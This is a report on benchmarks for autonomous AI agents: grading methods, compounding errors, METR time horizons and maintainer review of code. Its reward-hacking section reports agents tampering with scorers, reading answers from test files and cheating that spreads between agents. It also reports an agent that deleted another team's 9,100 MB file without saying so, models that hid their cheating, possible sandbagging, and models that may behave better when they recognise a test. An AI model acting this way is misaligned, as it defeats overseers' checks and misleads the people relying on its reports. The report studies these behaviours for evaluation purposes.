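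In the wine example, suppose completion is 1, robustness is 0.5, and the weights are 0.8 and 0.2. The agent would have scored 0.9 if it had broken no rule. But it changed every price in the shop, so it scores 0, even though it later restored them.

Ye and colleagues ran each task three times and counted a run as a pass if it scored above 0.75. On the tasks without images or video, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 82.9% at least once and Claude Opus 4.6 passed 82.4%. But Gemini passed only 57.8% on all three runs, while Opus passed 70.4%. The share passed at least once is a better guide to what a model can do, while the share passed every time is a better guide to whether a manager could leave it alone with the job. Both models now have successors, and Opus 4.8 passed 75.2% of the general office tasks on all three runs, up from 70.8% for Opus 4.6.

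The researchers then made the simulated services fail at random. As the failure rate rose from 0 to 60% of requests, the share of tasks that models passed at least once hardly changed, but the share they passed every time fell by up to 24 percentage points. An agent that looks dependable when every service works may therefore need supervision in an office where services often fail.

For their best-known result, they gave a model judge the full transcript of each run, including every tool call, and the source code of the grading program. The judge missed 12 (44%) of the 27 safety violations that the full system found, and 15 (13%) of the 118 robustness problems. It had access to the agent's steps, although the paper presents the result as a failure of grading without such access. It lacked only the server logs and snapshots, and when the researchers added the logs, it missed the same 12 violations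 and raised two false alarms.

The result therefore supports only the narrower conclusion that a program that checks each action against a list of forbidden ones is more reliable than a model that judges the record. The model's judgments sometimes excused what the agent had done. A grader given only the finished work would presumably miss even more. The 44% figure is imprecise, though, because there were only 27 violations.

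Claw-Eval also has 38 consultations in which a simulated user reveals information gradually. Models that asked well-aimed questions in a sensible order were much more likely to succeed on all three runs (a correlation of 0.87), while the number of exchanges had almost no correlation with success (0.07). The stronger correlation is partly due to the grading, which already rewards good questions. Still, the result is a reason not to count every question an agent asks as a lapse in autonomy.

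### Whole projects and compounding errors

*HandsOffBench* (Chua, 2026) tests whether agents can finish everyday projects made up of many tasks from beginning to end. It was released in December 2026 and has 32 projects based on the needs of people from varied backgrounds. The projects run in a simulated world with 70 web applications and 194 services that store data as the agent works. Later stages depend on earlier decisions, calculations and files, and a run can take thousands of steps. Programs check the final state and rubric-based graders assess the files, using an average of 195 criteria per project.

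The best model fully completed 31.5% of the subtasks with a minimal harness and 38.5% with a fuller one. No combination of model and harness completed any project.

That zero partly reflects a strict standard. If finishing a project means meeting all 195 criteria, an agent with an independent 99% chance of meeting each one would finish only about 14% of projects. The subtask scores are more informative, but they are also low. The best system left more than 60% of subtasks incomplete.

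Chua also had agents attempt some of the subtasks in isolation, with the same scoring criteria. The agents did substantially better than they did inside whole projects, so the difficulty of the subtasks can't explain all the failures. Inside a project, an agent has to build on its own earlier work, including its mistakes, and keep track of a much longer history.

Even rare mistakes accumulate over a long project. If an agent has a 95% chance of getting each step right, its chance of getting 20 steps right in a row is:

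0.95^20 ≈ 0.36

This assumes that the result of one step doesn't change the odds at the next and that the agent can't repair a mistake. An agent that can repair mistakes is more likely to finish. An unnoticed mistake that spoils later steps doesn't lower the chance of finishing any further, because the run has already failed, but it does leave less of the work correct. Longer tasks give an agent more chances to go wrong, which is one reason researchers estimate time horizons, the length of task that a model can complete at a given success rate.

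*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Gupta, 2026) shows how mistakes spread in programming. Ten coding agents completed an average of 95% of requests given one at a time, but only 51% when the requests came in chains of 20, with each request building on the last. If the errors had been independent, the agents would have finished few whole chains but still completed about 95% of the requests in them.

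The agents usually declared a request finished once their own tests passed, even when those tests had missed a mistake. After a missed mistake, the next request failed about twice as often. When asked whether a piece of code was correct, the agents were right only 53% of the time. Telling an agent that its work was wrong and giving it one chance to repair it raised completion in the chains to 59%. If a person supplies that message, the agent is no longer fully autonomous, but this takes far less work than steering every step.

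Benchmarks can build these dependencies into their scores. *WebArena-Pro* (2026), which tests agents on websites, automatically marks a criterion as failed if the agent failed an earlier criterion on which it depends. In the price report, comparing prices depends on matching the products, which depends on finding the price lists. An agent that never finds the lists fails all three criteria, however plausible its comparison looks. If it meets a fourth, unrelated criterion, its partial score is 1/4, but its success score is zero because success requires all four.

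A fuller harness improved results on HandsOffBench, but adding to a harness can also make an agent worse. Salesforce Research's *EvoHarnessBench* tests this with 802 tasks from two earlier benchmarks, EnterpriseOps-Gym and Agents' Last Exam, which both use verifiers to check an agent's results. The model stays the same while the harness gains tools, reusable skills or specialist agents that the model can call on.

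Some leading agents began to fail tasks they had solved with a smaller harness. The largest loss was on Agents' Last Exam, where backward transfer, a measure of how performance on earlier tasks changes, was −34.7% after the harness gained more specialist agents. An agent's earlier score on Agents' Last Exam may therefore no longer hold after a company adds to its harness.

### Reaching the right result by cheating

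An agent can also pass an end-state check by cheating, which researchers call reward hacking. The security startup Gray Swan measures how often this happens on ordinary tasks. Its test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect.

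In one run, an agent had to free up space in a build cache, a store of files that several programming teams shared. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. A program that checked only the free space would have passed the agent.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, covers 20 models on this test, and Faisal reports the figure for Gemini 3.8 Flash:

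| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Each figure is an average over the 25 scenarios, so 8% could mean that a model cheated occasionally in many scenarios or every time in two. The figures also depend on how tempting the shortcuts are. The rates are more useful for comparing models than for predicting how often an agent will cheat in a particular office.

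Cheating can greatly inflate capability scores. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) examined 1,518 traces from 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks, in which an agent has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. With ordinary instructions, the models passed an average of 41.5% of the tasks. Excluding passes that involved cheating, such as finding a published solution online or reading the answer from the testing system's files, lowered the average to 26.1%.

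The strictest instructions, which listed forbidden methods and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, reduced the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four models cheated more when given a prompt against it. Some of the cheating also moved from web searches to probing the testing system, so blocking internet access would not have been enough.

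Asking an agent afterwards what it did is a poor check. In *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, Constantin (2026) reports that the AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks and found that all of them cheated and most would not admit it.

The risk of cheating grows when agents can see each other's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments with 20,111 agents in which agents were told that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted. In the first round, before seeing any teammates' work, 33% cheated, compared with 94% of agents that had seen a teammate's cheat succeed. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. An evaluator who tests an agent alone may therefore greatly underestimate how often it will cheat in a team.

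All of these studies depend on evidence that an agent leaves behind, and agents may be leaving less of it. In December 2026, the AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. Tool calls and server logs still show what an agent did, but they may not show why.

### When failure doesn't prove inability

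A failed run can mislead evaluators too, especially if they did little to draw out the model's abilities. Ye and colleagues varied the reasoning budget, which limits how much computation a model can use to work through a problem. Raising the budget from low to high increased the share of general tasks that Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on all three runs by 23.6 percentage points. GPT-5.4 gained at most 3.7 points. Testing both models only at the low budget would have made Gemini look much less capable than it was.

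Limits on time and steps have a similar effect. *WebArena-Pro* reports success rates for agents limited to 50 steps, so a slow but competent agent can fail because it runs out of steps. The result is fair if a user would set the same limit, but it is weak evidence about what the agent could do with more steps.

The test environment can also cause a failure. A website may be down, a password may be missing, or the checking program may reject a correct answer. For EverydayBench, Huang and colleagues discarded any run that ended in a timeout or technical failure and repeated it until it finished cleanly. This avoids blaming an agent for a broken server, but it may also excuse an agent that was too slow.

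The model may also recognise the test. An invented company, an unusually tidy set of files or an obvious temptation could reveal that the situation is artificial. The model might then be more cautious than it would be in ordinary use, or deliberately do badly (sandbagging). Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data. This makes it harder for a model to have learned the answers, but the model could still recognise that it is being tested. A low cheating rate could therefore be partly due to the model behaving well because it thinks it is being observed.

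If the trace shows that an agent completed a task without help or cheating, the agent can do that task at least some of the time, but a failure doesn't prove that it can't. Failures need the most care in tests of dangerous abilities, where wrongly concluding that an agent lacks an ability could lead a developer to leave out a safeguard. To narrow down why an agent failed, evaluators can have a person complete the task in the same environment, to confirm that it is possible, and then give the agent better tools, more time and more attempts. If its score keeps rising, they have not yet found its limit.

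## How long a task an agent can finish alone

The best-known estimate of what an agent can do alone is its time horizon, which METR introduced in 2025. It expresses an agent's ability as a length of task, measured in human working time. If a model has a 50% time horizon of two hours, METR expects about half of its attempts to succeed on software tasks that take a skilled person two hours. As in most agent benchmarks, the agent works without help and a program grades the result. The measure is appealing because people who haven't seen the tasks can understand two hours of work more easily than a score of 62%.

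### Timing people, then testing the model

METR's tasks mostly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest amount to looking up a fact, and the longest in the set that METR used until mid-2026 take a person about 30 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. METR hires professionals with an average of about five years' experience and times them on the tasks. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents.
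2. It sets aside the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the other times. If three people need two, four and eight hours, the task's length is (2 × 4 × 8)^(1/3) = 4 hours.
3. It puts the model in a harness and runs it six times on each task, up to a limit on time and text. Reviewers then look for cheating and correct the scores.
4. It fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time.

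The curve has this formula:

success probability = logistic(β × (log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^−x), turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the expression in brackets is zero and the chance of success is 50%.

Suppose a model has a horizon of 16 hours and a β of 0.6. For a one-hour task, log₂ 16 is 4 and log₂ 1 is 0, so the formula gives logistic(0.6 × 4), or about 92%. Other lengths work the same way:

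| Human time for the task | Chance that the model succeeds |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 99% |
| 1 hour | 92% |
| 3.2 hours | 80% |
| 16 hours | 50% |
| 64 hours | 23% |

This model's 80% horizon is therefore about 3.2 hours, a fifth of its 50% horizon, and its 99% horizon is only five minutes. METR publishes horizons at 50% and 80% but not at 99%, because measuring the 99% horizon would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. A manager who has no time to check an agent's work would probably want the 99% figure most.

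The formula can describe other kinds of work too. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) fits the same curve to mathematical puzzles from the website Project Euler.

### What the figure does and doesn't mean

The hours in a 16-hour horizon measure how hard the task is for people, not how long the model runs. METR observes that when agents complete a task, they are typically several times faster than people, so a successful run at a 16-hour task might take two or three hours.

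An agent also cannot reach a long time horizon by repeating short tasks. METR would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. A long task in METR's sense has parts that depend on each other. An example is debugging a complex system in which each fix exposes a new fault.

The human times also come from people who are new to the project. Suppose the retailer's analyst, who knows the firm's products, can write the weekly price report in one hour, while a freelancer would need four. METR's method would count the report as a four-hour task. An agent with a four-hour horizon might therefore replace only an hour of the analyst's time, and only half of its attempts would succeed.

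That 50 percent success rate is an average over different tasks. GPT-5's horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes when METR tested it on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. In most cases, then, a manager can find out whether an agent can do a particular job by having it try several times, but can't tell from the horizon alone.

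The mixture of easy and hard tasks also makes it difficult to infer how often an agent makes mistakes. If a model with a 16-hour horizon faced the same risk of a fatal error in every hour of human work, its chance of success would halve every 16 hours, and it would finish only 6% of 64-hour tasks. The curve above gives 23%. This gap could mean that agents become less likely to fail as a run goes on, or that some 64-hour tasks are easy for them. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) uses METR's records to study how the risk changes during a run. Its results depend on several assumptions, including that the spread of difficulty is the same for short and long tasks.

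### From one hour to a work week

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, March 2025) gave the first estimates, putting the 50% horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then one of the leading models, at around 50 minutes. A later version of the paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, put OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In its summary of the March findings, METR cautioned that agents could not reliably do even fairly low-skilled computer work, such as that of a remote executive assistant.

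In January 2026, METR released *Time Horizon 1.1*, a revised version of the measure. It increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. The first five rows below come from that release. The last comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) by Cotra, who works at METR.

| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
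|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The revision also showed how much the figures depend on the choice of tasks. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, though the model had not changed. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, raising the implied annual growth from about 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at about seven months. This agreement is weaker evidence for the trend than two independent estimates would be, because METR reused its old estimates for the earliest models and 155 tasks appear in both sets.

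The intervals in the table widen towards the bottom because METR was running out of tasks that the best models failed. METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than a model's 50% horizon to locate it. Cotra counted 19 software engineering tasks that METR expected to take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

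METR responded with a harder set of tasks. On November 20, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new set includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report in The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. The time horizon now doubles roughly every 3.6 months, so it grows about tenfold a year.

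Progress on this measure has been faster than even people at METR expected. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40 hours, the length of a work week.

### How wrong could the human times be?

A time horizon can't be more accurate than the human times it is based on. METR measured human times for only five of the 31 longest tasks in *Time Horizon 1.1* and relied on estimates for the rest. Across all 228 tasks, 29% had no valid human measurement. The November update extends the measure to tasks that few people could attempt while being timed, so estimates are likely to matter even more there.

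The measured human times have biases that partly offset each other. METR thinks they overstate how long an expert would take at work, because its participants start without the context that a regular employee has. Two other features push the times down. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that METR pays participants $50 to $100 an hour plus bonuses, including one for finishing faster than everyone else. METR also counts only successful attempts, so the people who struggled longest may drop out of the average.

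ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, tested how much these problems could matter by carrying the uncertainty in the human times through to the final results. The horizons moved a great deal:

- Taking failed human attempts into account raised them by 28% to 47%.
- A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Opus 4.6's 12 hours could then be about five or about 28.
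- Including the uncertainty in the human times widened the confidence intervals by 14%.

The doubling time, by contrast, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because if every task takes people twice as long as METR believes, every model's horizon is also twice as long and the interval between doublings stays the same. METR's data are therefore much better evidence of how fast agents are improving than of whether a particular agent can handle a 12-hour job.

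Only an error that changes with task length would distort the trend. ErnestScribbler suggests that such an error could arise if METR assigned more skilled people to the harder tasks, but lacked the data to test this. The longest tasks would then look shorter than they are for a typical professional, and METR would be underestimating recent progress.

### A stretch where longer isn't harder

The formula also assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for a model by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption. They reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and 26 models, replacing log₂ t with a curve that could be steep in some places and flat in others. They checked how well each version predicted results on tasks they had held back.

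The relationship between a task's length and its difficulty for the models was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task was hardly more difficult than a 2-minute one. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore took much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

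The correction mainly affects models from the GPT-4 period, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Some of the new estimates fall outside METR's original 95% confidence intervals. For the strongest models, the old and new curves are nearly the same. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth.

They also calculated an ability score for each model without using the time humans take on tasks. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's horizons almost perfectly, more closely than their own corrected horizons did. This supports using METR's chart to rank models or follow their progress, but it also suggests that the chart may be measuring a general ability at software tasks that only roughly translates into hours.

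Nobody knows yet whether the straight line continues through tasks that take days or weeks. Nguyen and Fithian point out that there could be another flat stretch there, where a small improvement could take a model from a two-day horizon to a two-week one. If the stretch is steep instead, real progress would look like a plateau.

### Tasks that a program can grade

Another objection is that METR's tasks differ from most jobs. Each comes with complete instructions and a program that scores the result, because METR could not otherwise grade thousands of runs. METR rates its tasks for "messiness" by counting how many of 16 features of real work they have that benchmarks usually leave out. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reports an average of 3.2 out of 16, with no task above 8.

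Clean tasks probably make the models look more capable than they are. AI companies train models partly by rewarding correct answers, which is easiest when a program can check them. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress has sped up mainly on measures of programming and mathematics, where checking is automatic, and warns that models may not have improved as quickly at work that is harder to check.

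METR largely accepts this criticism. It found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their results dropped substantially when it judged the work as a whole rather than scoring it with a program. METR also says that an eight-hour horizon would not let AI automate all jobs. When it applied the method to other fields, it found similar exponential trends but very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. The November update also includes tasks that require judgment, and models still do worse than people on them.

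The method may not work at all in some fields. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's own finding that, for tasks that involve understanding videos, the time a person needs was a poor predictor of whether a model would succeed. If a model is as likely to fail a five-minute task as a five-hour one, a time horizon is meaningless because no task length marks the model's limit.

### Horizons inside AI companies

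The most direct test of how well the benchmark predicts real work is how often agents complete jobs for employees. OpenAI has begun to publish such figures. In September 2026, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* announced that the company had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

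Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that agents at OpenAI generally succeeded more often in July than in January. But more than half of their successes on tasks expected to take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. If agents succeeded on 60% of such tasks, for example, they would have completed fewer than 30% alone. The time horizon estimated from the same records can therefore be much longer if assisted successes count.

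OpenAI published a second set of results in November, in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents, working without human help, completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Success varied widely by type of task. Agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex programming tasks involving inference, the process of running a trained model. OpenAI acknowledged that its models did worse on employees' tasks than on METR's original ones.

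*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) tried to measure the gap between the 80% horizons implied by benchmarks and those inside OpenAI and Google. It used the November results for OpenAI and, for Google, the company's published documentation of its Gemini 4 Argon model. It also included the horizons in *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very rapid AI progress.

| Source of the longer horizon | Compared with OpenAI's internal horizon | Compared with Google's internal horizon |
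|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores of the same models | 33 times as long | 41 times as long |
| Estimate for the best models on September 1, 2026 (26.7 hours) | 133 times as long | 177 times as long |
| *AI 2027* scenario | 111 times as long | 114 times as long |

Dividing 26.7 hours by 133 and 177 gives internal 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The benchmark figures need more care because METR did not measure them. Naam converted them from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, using estimates of the METR horizon that corresponds to each score.

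A rough check supports the smaller ratios better than the larger ones. If the ratio of 33 is also based on the 12-minute figure, the benchmark-based 80% horizon is about 6.6 hours. With the slope from the invented example, the 50% horizon is then about 33 hours, close to the work week in METR's November update. An 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, however, would imply a 50% horizon of more than 130 hours, or over three work weeks. Nothing in METR's update suggests that models such as GPT-6 Astra have horizons that long, so the ratios of 133 and 177 are probably too high.

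A gap of 33 or 41 times is still very large, and it could have several causes. Employees' tasks depend on unwritten knowledge of a project, and employees may reject work that a program would accept. A high score on the index that Naam used doesn't guarantee success at work either. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), six models attempted real tasks from Epoch AI, and none of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard expected of an employee.

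Some tasks may also be impossible, an objection that Naam addresses in an addendum. METR tries to remove broken tasks from its benchmark, but an employee may ask for something that can't be done. If 15% of requests were impossible, an agent would have to succeed on 94% of the possible ones to succeed on 80% overall. For the invented model, the 80% horizon would fall from 3.2 hours to 39 minutes, and the 50% horizon from 16 hours to about 10.6 hours. If more than 20% of requests were impossible, no agent could have an 80% horizon.

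The gap thus looks bigger at 80% than it would at 50%, as OpenAI's own results also suggest. If agents succeed on 46% of tasks that take about three hours and on 80% of tasks that take 12 minutes, a logistic curve through both points has a 50% horizon of a little over two hours. A work week is roughly 18 times that, which is still a large difference to explain. This estimate is rough because it assumes that both figures describe the same kind of task and the same models.

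Naam concludes that METR's chart is "wrong". His evidence is a strong reason not to use the chart to predict how long an agent can work unaided in an office, but it is a weaker criticism of METR, which had already warned that horizons would vary enormously between kinds of work.

Naam's claim about growth could matter more than the size of the gap. If horizons at work were always 33 times shorter than on the benchmark, they would stay about five doublings behind, or 18 months at the current pace. Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's trend predict, which would mean the lag is getting longer. Four months is a short period, though, and OpenAI reports that its researchers are giving agents increasingly complex work. If the new tasks are harder in ways that don't affect how long a person would be expected to take,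 the agents could improve considerably while their measured horizon barely changed.

### How long agents work alone in everyday use

Records from deployed products show even shorter periods of independent work, but they measure the agent's time, whereas a horizon measures how long the task would take a person. In Anthropic's study of Claude Code, stretches of work rarely exceeded 45 minutes. If the agent works five times as fast as a person, it does nearly four hours of human work in that time.

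How long an agent works on its own also depends on what the user asked for and when the user stepped in. Even the most capable model will work for only a few seconds if the user requests a one-line correction, while an agent can run for 45 minutes and produce nothing useful. Success rates on tasks of known length, like those from OpenAI, are therefore better evidence of what an agent can do alone.

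Naam complains that Anthropic has not released comparable data on how its own staff use agents. Outside evaluators have seen more, but in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

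## The same work judged by tests and by the people who would use it

Agents do worse on employees' tasks than on benchmarks, but it is hard to tell why, because both the tasks and the graders differ. METR has published two studies in which automatic tests and human reviewers judged the same code, so only the grader changed. Software suits this kind of study because users of the work have a formal way to accept or refuse it. A programmer proposes a change to a project's code by submitting a pull request. A maintainer, one of the people responsible for the project, then merges it or sends it back.

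### How SWE-bench Verified grades code

The larger study used SWE-bench Verified, for years the standard test of programming agents. Its problems come from 12 public Python projects. Each starts from an issue, such as a bug report, that a programmer has since resolved with a pull request. The agent gets the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix. A program then applies the agent's change and runs the tests. The tests that failed until the programmer's fix show whether the agent resolved the issue, and the tests that already passed show whether it broke anything else. The agent never sees the tests, and it succeeds if it passes all of them, without anyone reading its code.

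Programmers wrote the tests with one particular fix in mind, so a test can fail a different fix that works just as well. In 2024, OpenAI asked software engineers to check 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench for such problems, with three engineers on each task. The 500 tasks it kept became SWE-bench Verified.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that many unfair tests had survived the first review. The company audited 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5%, the tests required a detail that the issue didn't specify. For example, one set of tests looks for a function named "get_annotation", so a correct fix fails if it uses any other name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for work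 that the issue didn't describe. In one case, a programmer had fixed three faults in a mathematical function with a single pull request. The agent's instructions described only one of the faults, but the tests checked all three.

Some of the answers were also in the models' training data, since the projects are public and AI companies train on public code. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three other models about each problem, and all three could reproduce details of some issues or their solutions. Given a fragment of one issue, GPT-5.2 reproduced the exact condition the programmer had added to the code.

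The flawed problems found in the audit make up about 16% of the benchmark. An agent that could solve none of them without knowing the answer could score at most about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so the benchmark had little room left to show progress. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement but later estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken too. Epoch AI now labels the older benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

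Overly strict tests make agents look worse than they are. METR investigated the opposite error, where tests pass work that a maintainer would reject.

### Fifteen submissions, none ready to merge

METR's *Research Update*, published in August 2025, used 18 real issues from two large public projects, stdlib-js and hypothesis. METR had already used both projects in a trial of whether AI speeds up experienced programmers. Maintainers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours to resolve each issue, averaging 1.3 hours. One issue was a request for a function that cuts a section out of a text without splitting an emoji into its parts. The programmer who resolved it had written 26 tests.

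An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted the issues alone, without seeing the tests. Its solutions passed the tests 38% of the time (±19 percentage points). This is roughly the rate expected of a model with a time horizon of about an hour, so the issues were not unusually hard for it.

METR's researchers then read 15 of the submissions, leaving out runs in which the agent had found the original solution online. None was ready to merge, including the four that had passed every test. The researchers looked for five types of failure:

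| Type of failure | Submissions that failed the tests (11) | Submissions that passed the tests (4) |
|---|---|---|
| The main function is missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Important parts have no adequate tests | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation is missing or below the project's standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or similar errors | 73% | 75% |
| The code is wordy, fragile or hard to read and maintain | 64% | 50% |

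The automatic grader checks only for the first type, and it missed a fault in one of the four submissions that passed. The other four types matter because other people will have to work with the code. New tests will fail if a later programmer accidentally breaks the function, and documentation explains how to use it.

Each failure might be easy to fix, but every submission had at least three. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 42 minutes to make a submission mergeable, or 26 minutes if it had passed the tests. The maintainers had taken about three times as long as those 26 minutes to resolve an average issue, so an unacceptable submission that passed the tests could still have saved a programmer up to 52 minutes, minus the time spent reading it. METR calls these estimates very rough. Researchers made them by comparing the agent's code with the original solution, and the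 26-minute figure is based on only four submissions.

The small sample also makes "none out of 15" weaker evidence than it seems. Eleven of the submissions failed the tests, so only the four that passed could show that the tests were too generous. Even if half of all passing submissions were mergeable, a sample of four would contain no mergeable ones about 6% of the time.

### What maintainers accepted

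In March 2026, METR reported a larger study in which four maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 pull requests written by AI. Of these, 265 had passed the automatic tests and 31 had failed. The code came from Epoch AI's earlier runs of five models (Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.7 and 4.5, Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5) on 95 SWE-bench Verified issues.

The maintainers reviewed the pull requests on GitHub, the website they normally use for code review, without knowing who or what had written each one. For each pull request, they decided whether to merge it or request changes, gave a reason, and estimated how close it was to being mergeable.

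Maintainers disagree with each other, and a strict reviewer could make any author look bad. METR therefore mixed in 47 human-written fixes that the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. On average, they rated the human fixes as 90% of the way to being mergeable, so most of the disagreement seems to have been about finishing touches.

METR used the 68% to adjust the models' scores:

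adjusted share = share accepted / 0.68

If maintainers accept a model's fixes for 34% of the issues, its adjusted share is 0.34 / 0.68, or 50%. This means they accept the model's fixes half as often as they accept human-written fixes that the projects had already accepted.

METR's counts and the differences it reports imply these approximate averages for the five models:

| Standard | Share of the 95 issues |
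|---|---|
| Passed the automatic tests | 56% |
| Accepted by a maintainer, before adjustment | 21% |
| Accepted by a maintainer, after adjustment | Just over 30% |

After adjusting for the maintainers' strictness, the share of work they would merge is 24.2 percentage points lower than the share that passes the tests. Even with that adjustment, roughly half of the work that passed the tests would not have been merged.

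The adjustment is uncertain because it depends on only 47 human fixes. The true acceptance rate for human work could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 81%, and METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. The main finding still holds, because the gap would be about 18 points at the low end of that range and about 30 at the high end.

The formula also corrects only for maintainers who reject good work, not for those who accept bad work. Suppose they accept 68% of good fixes and 10% of bad ones. A model with 34% of its fixes accepted would then have good fixes for about 41% of the issues, not the 50% the formula gives. The human fixes can't show how often maintainers accept bad work, because the projects had already judged all of them to be good.

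METR assumed that maintainers would reject anything that failed the automatic tests. To check this, it had them review the 31 failed pull requests, which covered 27 issues, and found that the tests had rejected valid work on just one issue. Correcting for this error rate hardly changed METR's results. OpenAI's audit found many more unfair tests, but it had picked problems that o3 often failed. A maintainer might also reject a fix that failed an unfair test if the code was poor in other ways.

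The reasons for rejection differed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing fixes failed to solve the issue properly. With Opus 4, many fixes that would have failed the tests with earlier models passed, but maintainers rejected them for code quality. GPT-5's code was substantially worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5's by the maintainers' standards, even though the two models passed the tests on a similar number of issues (61 for GPT-5 and 63 for Claude Sonnet 4.5).

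### Did the gap grow?

The maintainers' adjusted acceptance rate rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the test scores. METR treats this as weak evidence that the gap is growing. The standard error is 5.5 points, so the data are also compatible with no widening. When METR included only models that had been the best available at release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. The gap widened for Sphinx and pytest but not for scikit-learn.

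A gap measured in percentage points can also grow while the quality of the passing fixes stays the same. If maintainers always accepted half of the fixes that pass the tests, the gap would be 16 points for a model that passes on 32% of issues, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did, and 33 points for one that passes on 66%, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. That increase is faster than the one METR measured, so the trend doesn't show that maintainers were accepting a shrinking share of passing fixes.

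### One attempt and no feedback

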